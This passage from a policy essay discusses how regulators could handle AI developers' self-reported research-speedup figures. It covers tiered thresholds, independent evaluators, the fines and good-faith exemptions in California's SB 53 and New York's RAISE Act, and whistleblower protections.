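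Mild consequences still leave firms with other motives to misreport, such as reassuring the public or impressing investors. Banks misreported LIBOR even though it had no regulatory threshold. Mild consequences may also achieve little. In Gujarat, more accurate reports reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them, so accurately reporting a figure of 2.1 may not make anyone safer if it leads only to another report.

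A series of thresholds, with lighter duties at the earlier ones as Anthropic's policy suggests, would keep much of the benefit. For example, a company could face an outside review and monthly reports when the upper end of its speedup estimate reaches 2, and tighter security when its central estimate reaches 2. The regulator should decide whether to order a halt based on an independent evaluator's examination of the company's data, not on the company's own figure. Because the early duties are light, the company would have little reason to avoid them, and the evaluator would already be inside the company if its progress kept accelerating.

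A company that knows the later steps bring in an evaluator may start skewing its figures at the first step to keep the evaluator out. Regular inspections of every large developer, whatever figure it reports, would reduce this risk.

Some responses fall between a review and a halt. The Institute for Progress proposes giving companies above a carefully set threshold incentives to move staff and compute from the riskiest automated research to other work, such as making AI safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. A company that can keep using its chips loses less than one that has to leave them idle, so it has less reason to hide a high figure. But a regulator would have to tell risky research from safety research, and the two often use the same methods.

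### Penalties, good faith and whistleblowers

Both states reduced their fines before the laws reached their current form. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York also cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Since the main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

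A company that fears punishment for an honest mistake may publish nothing, or something too vague to be useful. California therefore exempts statements that a company made "in good faith" and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". In the LIBOR cases, the English test was what the submitter believed, and the American test was whether the bank could have borrowed at the submitted rate. California's exemption requires both kinds of test to be met, so a company must honestly believe its statement and have a reasonable basis for it. A company that believed its speedup multiple was 2.1 but reported 1.9 would not qualify, even if 1.9 was a defensible estimate.

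It would still be hard to prove what a company believed, so the rule should attach its most reliable penalties to breaches that leave a record: failing to file a plan, leaving out an approved specification, changing the baseline without permission or destroying test results. A court can establish any of these without deciding what the true multiple was.

The rule also needs a way to detect breaches. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 extended protection for whistleblowers, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes, but the legislature removed contractors from that protection.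 A speedup rule should cover them, because a company may hire outsiders to run its tests or surveys. New York's law has no whistleblower protections or third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Anthropic's own policy fills part of the gap for its employees. They can report a suspected breach anonymously, and one of the people they can report to is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises not to retaliate, and it does not let non-disparagement agreements stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also shares the unredacted version of each risk report with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version was misleading. But these promises are voluntary, and reports of breaches go to people inside the company. A legal rule could let staff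 and contractors report confidentially to the regulator.

Such a route is more useful if the earlier parts of the rule are in place. Without a filed plan, an employee who thinks a figure of 1.8 is too low can complain only about the company's judgement. If the company has filed a plan to report five specifications and reports only four, the employee can send the regulator the missing result.
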